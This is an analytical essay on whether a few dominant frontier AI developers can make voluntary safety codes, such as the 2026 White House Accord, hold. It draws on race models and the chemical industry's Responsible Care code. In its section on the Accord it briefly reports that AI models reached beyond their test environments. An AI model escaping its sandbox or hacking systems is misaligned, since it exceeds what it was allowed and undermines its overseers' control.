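# Does Concentration Among Frontier AI Developers Make Voluntary Safety Codes Hold?

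## What AI developers have promised, and why a promise may not hold

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2023 they have responded to worries about the safety of those models mostly with voluntary codes, which are sets of safety promises that companies adopt, alone or together, without a law requiring it. The alternative is a mandate, which is a legal safety duty with penalties for breach.

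Some policymakers and executives think voluntary codes are enough. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. President Donald Trump told reporters at the time that the signers were "really going to be policing each other" because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, described the developers as "moving together as one" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also said the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them.

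These were remarks to the press, not a worked-out theory, but they reflect a serious argument. Six companies can watch one another more closely than six hundred could, and each of the six has a great deal to lose. The argument therefore rests on concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of an industry's output, sales or key inputs. For example, a country's cement industry is concentrated if four firms sell nine-tenths of the cement. The claim that concentration among frontier developers makes their safety promises hold needs testing.

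### Why firms break good promises

Suppose six restaurants share a street, and rats run freely between their kitchens. Treating one kitchen costs its owner $1,000 a month and prevents $3,000 a month in lost trade, spread equally across the six restaurants at $500 each. If all six owners treat their kitchens, each pays $1,000 and gains $3,000. But an owner who acts alone loses $500 overall, and an owner who stops while the other five continue saves $1,000 and loses only $500 in trade.

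Economists call that last move free riding, which means benefiting from others' safety efforts without paying one's share of the cost. Every owner has the same incentive, so the likely result is six untreated kitchens, although all six owners would be $2,000 a month better off with clean ones. AI developers face a similar problem. A developer that spends two months checking whether its new model could help somebody make a pathogen protects the public and, indirectly, its competitors, who would share in the backlash after a disaster, but it alone has to pay for the tests and delay its release.

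The backlash matters because firms in the same industry often share a reputation, so one firm's accident can damage the public standing of them all. A diner who falls ill at one restaurant may tell her friends to avoid every restaurant on the street. Something similar happened in AI in 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Duball credits the incident with starting the safety push that preceded the Accord, and that push affected the whole group of leading developers. A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it also means that a careful firm shares the benefits of its care with them.

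Suppose the restaurants adopt a code, and every owner who promises a clean kitchen may put a sticker in the window. The owner with the dirtiest kitchen gains most from the good name the sticker gives, because the good restaurants already have regulars who trust them. This tendency of a code to attract poor performers is called adverse selection. Another owner means to keep his promise when he signs, but after a few months he notices that no diner looks in the kitchen, and he cancels the cleaner. Economists call this moral hazard, which here means doing less than promised after joining because outsiders cannot see what is done. AI is badly exposed to moral hazard because customers have almost no way of telling how thoroughly a company tested its model.

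The familiar remedies are monitoring, sanctions and outside enforcement. Monitoring is any way for someone outside the firm to learn whether it keeps the code, such as a visit from a health inspector or from the owner next door. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on a firm for breaking the code, such as expulsion, exposure, a fine or loss of access to a market. Taking away a restaurant's sticker is a mild sanction. An outside enforcer is a body independent of the industry, usually a regulator, that can punish a firm when the code fails to correct it, as a city can by closing the restaurant.

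Someone who owned four of the six restaurants would get back $2,000 on each $1,000 treatment, and so would pay for it even without a code. This makes the argument from concentration attractive, but the argument depends heavily on the size of each firm's share.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced the first joint code for frontier AI, a set of eight voluntary commitments by seven companies. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On September 12, eight more companies made matching promises: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. According to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the commitments included internal and external testing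 before release, protection against cyberattacks and disloyal staff, labels on AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks. The testing was to include red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults, and to cover misuse, harm to society and national security dangers such as biological and cyber threats.

The July and September texts differ in which models they cover. The July promises that concern particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase Ee and O'Brien highlight in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* for its explicit focus on the frontier. On a strict reading, a company behind the leaders could release its best model yet without those promises applying. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets the threshold at the company's own most advanced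 model, so it covers the company's next major advance even if the company trails the industry. The same pledge to test models can therefore require different things of different firms, depending on how the text defines its scope.

Both texts were also meant to be temporary. In the July document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep the commitments in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration presented the codes as a first step while it worked on regulation. The companies did not control whether or when that regulation would arrive, and until it did, no one was clearly responsible for enforcing the promises. O'Brien and Miller, covering the July announcement for the Associated Press, noted that some of the promises called for third-party oversight without detailing who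 would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in South Korea, and four more have joined since. All of them promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the developer will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve.

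Under a typical framework, a company picks the abilities that worry it most, usually helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. For each ability, it describes a threshold at which the risk would be severe. It tests models during training, before release and afterwards. When a model gets near a threshold, the company adds safeguards against misuse and tightens security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the safeguards are not good enough, the company stops developing or releasing the model.

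OpenAI's framework has two such levels. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The "Critical" level covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plan to release the model.

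All twelve frameworks have provisions for accountability and for updating the policy, but only nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. Without that commitment, a company might pass a dangerous model because it put too little effort into the tests. The promises also differ in how firmly they are worded. Meta writes that if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated, "we will stop development". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, barely commits itself, outlining thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

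These policies leave much room for moral hazard because the developer chooses the thresholds, usually runs the tests, reads the results and can rewrite the policy. California's Senate Bill 53 partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which makes the once voluntary code partly mandatory. However, its passage on thresholds requires developers to describe the ones they use and largely leaves the choice to them.

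The industry also has a standing body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded shortly after the July 2023 announcement. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists its aims as advancing safety research, identifying best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, and sharing information with lawmakers, academics, civil society and the rest of the industry. Those aims do not include inspecting or punishing members, so the Forum can help a developer that wants to improve its safety practices but isn't set up to compel a reluctant one.

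### The White House Accord

The newest and shortest code is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Its text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has two pages, one of them for signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later documents list SpaceX instead. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed a code in 2023, did not sign this one.

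Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitments at length. Each company undertakes to have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
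2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

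Recent incidents prompted the accord's words about hacking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. Much of the rest was not new. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form, or had promised them before.

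Under the Accord's four layers, each of the six companies polices itself, which is weaker than the companies "policing each other", as Trump put it. Each company runs its own controls, staffs its own team, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. Their only joint commitment is to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Nothing in the four commitments lets Google inspect OpenAI's controls or obliges Meta to tell Anthropic what its auditor found, though the companies may well learn a good deal about each other informally. It is also unclear whether auditors whom the companies choose and pay can do the job.

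Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump did name the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could go after bad uses of AI, but that is a threat against misuse, not a penalty for companies that neglect their audits. The Accord does allow for later regulation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This wording is more tentative than that of 2023, when signers promised to carry on until regulation came.

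Some critics wanted legal measures immediately. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that American states have a political opportunity, and a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Zuckerberg responded to such doubts by calling the Accord "a start".

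It had no dates at first. On December 3, 2026 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out from the White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
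| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which will check whether the company is keeping the Accord |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the December work includes roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity. The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses its softest wording for the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to have meet by the end of January.

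The deadlines cover setting up the oversight process, not its results. A company must hire an auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet every deadline without having a completed audit, though it would at least be easier to question. Faisal (2026) observes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no date for having the full safeguards in operation, and the agreement contains no clear penalty for missing the dates it does set. Faisal also reports that the task force will now deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which would give the Forum a role in the Accord that it did not have in September.

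Some argue that a few dominant firms will take safety measures on their own, because each would bear a large share of the losses from a disaster and has few rivals to monitor. Sceptics of voluntary codes reply that even a few firms will gradually stop keeping their promises unless someone inspects them and punishes violations. Others think concentration makes matters worse, because dominant companies have less to fear from their customers and more influence over the officials who might regulate them.

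## The case that a few dominant firms can supply safety themselves

The strongest case for self-policing combines its supporters' remarks with the economics behind them. Rugaber and colleagues reported that, after the White House meeting on September 29, Trump said of the executives that "they understand that they have to self-police". His two better-known phrases, that "their companies are at stake" and that they would be "policing each other", are separate claims, because companies can fear for their own survival without watching each other, or the reverse.

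In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, recalled that a House task force and a Senate working group had both published principles for AI in 2024. He said much of that work was already obsolete because the developers were so far ahead, and that agreement in Congress had been "elusive". The companies, by contrast, had just signed a document. On this view, a voluntary code only has to be better than the law Congress would actually pass, and to arrive sooner. Johnson still wanted Congress to have a role. He promised that it would keep "steady hands at the wheel", and *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that he spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short.

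Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is friendly to the Accord but more guarded. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

Anthropic's version relies on rivalry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the company set out to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", and calls the result a "race to the top". The idea seems to be that rivals will have to copy a careful developer if it also succeeds commercially. If buyers can tell which developers are careful, concentration may help here too, because six developers are easier to compare than sixty.

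These statements draw on four arguments, and each could fail while the others hold. A large firm bears more of any industry-wide loss, so it has more reason to prevent one. A few firms can watch one another more easily than many can, and they can also reach agreement more easily. Since the same few firms will deal with one another for years, each can punish cheating by later withdrawing its own cooperation.

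### A firm with enough at stake

The argument about large firms goes back to the American economist Mancur Olson and his book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson was writing about shared goods, which benefit every member of a group, including those who didn't contribute. He argued, contrary to a common assumption, that rational members of a large group usually won't act on their common interest, because each gets only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution.

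Olson made an exception for groups with one very large member. If that member's share of the group's benefit is worth more than the full cost of the good, the member gains even by paying for all of it. He called such a group "privileged". The owner of four of the six restaurants in the earlier example is such a member.

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI developer $100 million and brings the industry $150 million, which the firms share in proportion to their sales. A firm would pay for the measure alone only if it had at least two thirds of the industry's sales, because a smaller firm's part of the benefit wouldn't cover the cost. A firm with half the sales would lose $25 million, even though the measure is worth more to the industry than it costs. An industry in which one firm has half the sales is highly concentrated by most standards, but not concentrated enough for that firm to fund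 this measure alone.

The market share at which a firm would pay for a safety measure unprompted depends on how much the measure benefits the industry relative to its cost. If spending the same 1 brought the industry a benefit of 6, any firm with more than a sixth of the market would pay for it, including each of five equal firms. The argument is probably strongest for cheap precautions against large losses, such as basic protection against model theft, which may need no code at all once the firms are big. It is more doubtful for expensive measures with moderate benefits for the industry, which could easily include a long delay to a release.

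Olson also observed that in privileged groups the large member carries most of the burden while the small ones benefit and contribute little, which he called a tendency towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Even so, the group usually ends up with too little of the shared good, because the large member stops contributing when the next unit is no longer worth it to that member alone. The chemical industry offers some support for the pattern, since large firms were more likely than small ones to join its safety code, though joining a code is easier than complying with it.

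### How many firms have to act

If no firm is large enough to act alone, several might still gain by acting together. Suppose there are five equal firms, and each adoption of the measure gains the industry 1.5, or 0.3 per firm, while the adopter pays 1. A firm that adopts it alone loses 0.7, but if all five adopt it, each gains 0.5 after paying for it.

| Firms taking the measure, out of five | Net gain to each firm that takes it | Gain to each firm that does not |
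|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | none left |

With five equal firms, the smallest group that gains by acting has four members. With twenty equal firms, each adoption brings every firm 0.075, and the smallest such group has fourteen. Concentration therefore reduces the number of firms that must sign, and four executives are easier to bring together than fourteen. But a code must still cover a similar share of the industry, 80% with five firms and 70% with twenty.

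The group of four is also stable, in the sense used by economists who study cartels and environmental treaties, because no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. If one of the four left, the remaining three would lose 0.1 each by carrying on, so they would stop too, and the firm that left would get nothing instead of 0.2. The fifth firm gets 1.2 without adopting the measure and would get only 0.5 by joining. The four therefore keep the measure without any penalty for leaving, and the fifth free rides.

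A code signed by all five firms would be better for the industry but is less secure, because any one of them can leave, receive 1.2 instead of 0.5, and count on the other four to continue. A four-firm code is stable only if three conscientious firms would abandon a safety measure because the fourth had, which is a slightly uncomfortable threat to rely on. If the three continued anyway, the firm that left would receive 0.9.

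The example so far counts only the cost of the measure itself. A frontier developer that spends two months on extra tests may also lose customers to rivals that skip them. Suppose this loss is 0.4. Each participant now pays 1.4 in total, so four firms are no longer enough. All five must take part, and each then gains 0.1. If the loss is 0.6, even five firms are not enough, because each would end up 0.1 worse off.

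That last result is too pessimistic, because a firm cannot fall behind rivals who have slowed down with it. If the loss shrank in proportion to the number of rivals who joined, a member of a group of four would have only one of its four rivals racing ahead, and a loss of 0.6 would fall to 0.15. Each member would then gain 0.05, so four firms would again be enough, and if all five joined, the loss would disappear. A firm that slowed down before any other would still lose 1.3, which is why the agreement matters. The agreement removes a large part of the loss each firm would take by keeping its promise. It also gives each firm a new reason to break the promise, since a firm that defects while the others hold back can take their customers.

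Experimental evidence suggests that fear of falling behind pushes competitors towards unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but they built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The researchers trace unsafe play to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and appetite for risk. This behaviour occurred even with two competitors, the fewest a race can have. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment doesn't test whether the prospect of a shared loss would restrain competitors.

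### Harm that never enters the sum

The calculations above include only the costs and benefits to the firms. If one company bought all five, it would adopt the original measure, paying 1 to gain 1.5. But it would reject a measure that cost 2, saved the industry 1.5 and saved everyone else 10, and so would five perfectly coordinated firms. Concentration can solve the free-rider problem among the firms, but it does nothing about harm to people outside the industry.

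This gap is serious because much of the potential harm from AI falls on people other than its developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a typical market failure and gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer does not. Companies have even less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

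Supporters could answer that much of the harm does come back to the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, which is presumably what Trump meant by the companies being "at stake". This is a fair point about an accident that a newspaper could trace to one developer, but it is weaker for the disasters people worry about most. A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, so it could lose no more from a disaster that cost the world $10 trillion than from one that cost $1 trillion.

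The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) reach a related result in *Racing to Ruin*, which models a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. In their model, a disaster ends all the firms' profits. Even a monopolist continues past the first sign of danger, until the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. Two competing firms never stop earlier than the monopolist would, and they may go further.

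In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms' own losses at least restrain them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) rejects even this. If a developer expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system regardless, it faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or goes ahead, so its choice depends only on the difference between winning and losing, however large the catastrophe. On this argument, telling executives that their companies are at stake would not slow them down at all.

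The conclusion follows only if a developer's restraint has no effect on what its rivals do. If a rival would respond to a pause by pausing too, waiting does reduce the risk, and the size of the disaster matters again. Much of the case for self-policing therefore depends on whether developers can see and respond to one another's restraint.

### Watching, agreeing and retaliating

If the five equal firms face the same choice every year, each earns 0.5 a year while all of them keep the code. A firm that secretly drops the measure earns 1.2, a gain of 0.7. If the others find out after a year and drop the measure too, the cheat loses 0.5 for every year the code stays broken, so two years of retaliation outweigh the gain. The number of firms barely changes the temptation. With twenty firms, a cheat gains about 0.93 in the first year, which two years of retaliation still outweigh.

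The number of firms probably does affect how soon the others notice a cheat, since watching four rivals is clearly less work than watching nineteen. But a skipped safety test leaves few traces, and a developer may be no more able than a customer to find out what happened inside a competitor. If the others took three years to catch the cheat among the five, it would have gained 2.1, and they would need more than four years of retaliation to wipe that out. Retaliation also harms the public, because the firms punish a cheat by becoming less safe themselves.

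The most careful support for this part of the case comes from a second paper by the same two economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate in the background. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can support, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow with the gap. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

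An equilibrium in this model is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm could improve on by changing its own conduct alone. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and a lasting joint pause is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and a more restrained pattern called pacing are equilibria. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other wait for safety to catch up, unless they have already gone too far beyond it. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and flat-out racing is not. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also favour pacing. The firms in the model care only about profit, and restraint would be easier still if they gave any weight to harm outside the industry.

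A defender of the Accord needs roughly this result. In the intermediate range, each firm will hold back if it expects the other to, even if it is no more virtuous than before and fears no fine. A public meeting at which six executives sign the same page might help create that expectation. The model shows that a voluntary code need not be pointless, though it has two firms instead of six, and the paper does not make this claim about the Accord.

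Secrecy weakens the result. Developers often have more capable models in house than the ones they sell. When Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide new capabilities until deployment, pacing became harder to sustain because the firm could build a lead before its rival could respond. Cheating became more attractive as that delay grew.

Their earlier model, in which a firm that stops can never restart, gives a similar answer. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology past a definite limit. According to the paper, this reasoning extends to more than two firms, so in that ideal case restraint depends on good information rather than on the number of rivals. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival too likely to be the type that never stops, both race until disaster in every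 equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can at first make the outcome worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

The executives describe their position in much the same way. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. An agreement among a few firms is supposed to make a pause possible when each firm would pause only if the others did.

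By September Amodei, the person most closely associated with the race to the top, no longer relied on it alone. He still hopes for such a race, but he now thinks investing in safety is not enough unless developers also slow the rate at which their models improve. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and says some of this coordination will need government support.

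The legal difficulty is antitrust law, which prohibits rivals from conspiring to restrict competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risk, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from trying them even when the benefit is clear. A handful of dominant firms can reach an agreement quickly, but scrutinizing such agreements is part of antitrust officials' job.

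### Races with more or fewer runners

Retaliation is impossible if the first developer to build a very powerful system wins everything, because there is no later chance to punish it for cutting corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study this case in *Racing to the Precipice*, and their conclusions partly favour concentration.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", *e*,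 so at the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and the gain is smaller when capability counts for more. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a 1/*n* chance with *n* equal teams. The two effects balance when safety equals µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams mean less safety because each team wins less often and so bears less of the harm from its own recklessness, as in Olson's argument about small shares.

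The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is at its maximum and µ is 2, which makes the largest possible gap in capability worth twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

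Going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster in every row, and the authors suggest encouraging teams to merge. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. With enmity at one half and µ, the relative importance of capability, at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety then, and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race.

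The results about knowledge are less favorable to mutual monitoring. The race is safest when no team knows anything about any team's capability. When everyone knows everything, a leader who sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. At low enmity, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, but it is never safer than complete ignorance.

Later work suggests that this finding is fairly fragile. Emery, Park and Trager, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, point out that developers who learn they are close in capability may race harder, but those who learn they are far apart may relax. Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that the slightest lead guarantees a win. Emery, Park and Trager allow for luck, and find that full information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is nearly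 decisive. In less decisive races, openness usually helps. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) also warns that a competitor who lacks information may overestimate a rival and put too much into speed.

If a voluntary code is to share information, it seems much more useful to share how careful each firm has been than how good its model is. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn about capability, and so know how hard they must race, whereas the firms in *Racing to Ruin* learn that a rival has stopped, and so know that they can stop too.

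In most newer models, firms race less recklessly when there are fewer of them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". According to the same summary, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response, which lends some support to the idea of a race to the top.

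Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can cause firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait so they can learn from a rival's experiments at no cost.

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts numbers on the race and applies them to the Accord. In its model, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. In an illustrative scenario, three developers racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 53% for two developers and 81% for four or five. These probabilities are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. A single rule that slowed all three developers to the pace best for their joint profits would reduce the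 chance to 6%. That pace ignores losses to everyone else, so the public would presumably want to go slower still.

Gan also tests what happens if one developer slows to that pace by itself. Its two rivals slow only partway, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. For small changes, rivals slow down only if the winner's prize is large enough relative to the value each developer keeps regardless. Any prize is enough with two developers, but it must be more than three times that value with three developers and more than twenty-four times with six. A cautious leader therefore has more influence in a very concentrated industry, but this fades quickly as rivals are added.

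The Accord has no provisions on speed, so in this model it would not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if its audits led developers to devote more computing power to safety. In the model, raising safety work from 5% to 25% of every developer's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the developers respond by racing faster. But the model imposes this increase on every developer, while the Accord only calls for them to check their controls.

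Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down together would fail, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Gan's developers choose a pace once and keep it, so none of them can respond to a broken promise. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, largely because the firms in it can respond to what a rival does, provided they can see it.

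## The case that codes fail without inspection and penalties

Sceptics of voluntary codes think that usually nobody notices when a firm breaks its promise, although the models that favour self-policing depend on somebody noticing. They also think that fellow members can do little about a cheat even when they catch one. Their main evidence comes from the American chemical industry, which adopted a safety code called Responsible Care in 1989 and ran it for more than a decade without compulsory outside inspection. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the best-known study of the code, compared the firms that had joined with the rest of the industry. It found that members tended to pollute more than other firms in their line of business and improved no faster.

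### The chemical makers' promise

In 1984 a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In the industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Chemical firms therefore shared a reputation, much as AI developers do.

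The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade association (now the American Chemistry Council), made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning, pollution, worker safety and how distributors and customers handled chemicals. The association's members, about 180 firms, made most of the industry's output.

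Responsible Care set out practices for firms to follow but no specific targets for them to meet. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the code.

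The White House Accord also largely lets each company set its own required level of safety, but its call for an external auditor goes further than Responsible Care did in its first fifteen years.

### How a code can hide its worst members

Suppose ten chemical companies come under public pressure after an accident. Without a code, one might publish its emissions and rebuild its worst plant, while another hires a publicist. A regulator or an environmental group can see the difference and put pressure on the second company. If all ten companies sign the same code, the differences between them are much harder to see. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen".

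Signing a code also works as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member can argue that it wasn't negligent because it followed the accepted practice of its industry. This defense is most valuable to the firms most likely to have an accident, so they have a strong reason to join. Once they have joined, they are under less pressure to spend money on safety. Adverse selection and moral hazard both arise here because outsiders can see which firms have signed but not which have complied.

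If a newspaper could print a reliable ranking of the ten companies' safety, a company could not hide poor safety by signing the code. For this reason King and Lenox suggest that a code may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge each firm and have no stake in the industry. Their candidates include regulators, independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups.

Other scholars think the need for formal penalties is overstated. A chief executive may be ashamed to hear in front of other chief executives that their company is lagging, and the chemical association considered this its most effective form of pressure. Managers may also come to accept duties they once rejected. Through Responsible Care, the association asked managers to take some responsibility for a chemical after it left the factory, which many of them had not previously seen as their job. Firms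 can also teach one another. Cutting waste often saves money, so a manager who learns how at an association workshop may need no further encouragement. Leading firms have some reason to help laggards, because a laggard's next accident would hurt them too.

Shame, norms and shared know-how would presumably work better among six companies than among 180, because six chief executives can know one another well. If they are enough, a code's members should improve faster than other firms, and the worst members should improve most, since they have the most to be ashamed of and to learn. If the sceptics are right, dirty firms should be more likely to join, and members should improve no faster than other firms.

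### What the emissions records show

Researchers could test these predictions in the chemical industry because the Environmental Protection Agency has required American factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release since 1987. King and Lenox collected the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. About a tenth of the firms were members of Responsible Care, and they owned roughly a third of the plants.

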